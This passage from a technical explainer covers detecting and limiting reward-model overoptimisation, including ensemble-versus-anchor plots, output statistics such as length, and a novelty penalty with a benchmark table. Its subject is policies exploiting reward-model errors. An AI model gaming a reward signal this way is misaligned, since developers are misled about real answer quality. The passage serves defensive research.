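The developer can then plot the gap between the combined score and the anchor as the search deepens. For best-of-n, the developer can generate one pool of, say, 512 responses per prompt, select the best of the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and record the combined score, the anchor and the members' disagreement for each selection. Using the same pool at every depth keeps differences between samples from obscuring the trend. In reinforcement learning, the developer plots the gap across checkpoints instead of search depths.

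Some widening of the gap is normal even when the errors are harmless, so a falling anchor is the clearer warning. If the anchor falls and the members disagree more as the gap widens, some of them are less affected by the exploit, and a more pessimistic rule may help. If the members continue to agree, the error is probably shared, and the developer needs new labels, a different kind of scorer or an earlier stop.

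Developers can look for shared mistakes by tracking simple statistics of the output throughout optimisation, such as length, the share of responses with lists, the amount of text copied from the prompt, the number of specific figures, and the rate of refusals. Such statistics revealed the habits that persisted despite Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles. A change isn't necessarily a fault, since longer answers may be better. The developer can have raters compare optimised responses with ordinary ones of similar length. If the optimised responses win by less than they do when lengths aren't matched, length explains part of their apparent advantage.

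### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A penalty on unfamiliar responses can catch some shared mistakes even when the members agree. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, built one by reversing a technique that rewards agents for exploring. They train a small network $P$ to predict the features $T$ that a reward model computes inside one of its layers, using typical responses only. On familiar responses the prediction is accurate, and on unfamiliar ones it tends to be poor. The new score subtracts the prediction error:

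$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$$

They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a single reward model. The predictor learned from the Llama model's answers to grade-school math problems (GSM8K). The table gives the percentage of correct answers with best-of-512 on new GSM8K problems, harder math problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard).

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
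|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model's accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell with more draws, and the penalty prevented most of that fall. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. On BigBench-Hard, the combination's accuracy still fell from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0%.

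Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first. Typical answers follow the format, so the penalty favours answers that do, whether or not their reasoning is better.

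Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because they also predicted unfamiliar responses well. Predicting the features of a random network, as the original exploration technique does, gave at most 74.9% on GSM8K with 512 draws, so the features must reflect something about the task.

A novelty penalty complements an ensemble because it doesn't depend on disagreement among the members. Like Dai and colleagues' treatment of unsupported tokens, it can't catch mistakes that the members learned from the data. It can also reject a good answer because the approach is unusual, which matters most on hard problems where typical answers are wrong. Yu and colleagues' main experiments use one reward model at a time, so they don't show how much the penalty would add to an ensemble. A developer can find out by adding the penalty to the combined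 score and repeating the plot of score against anchor.
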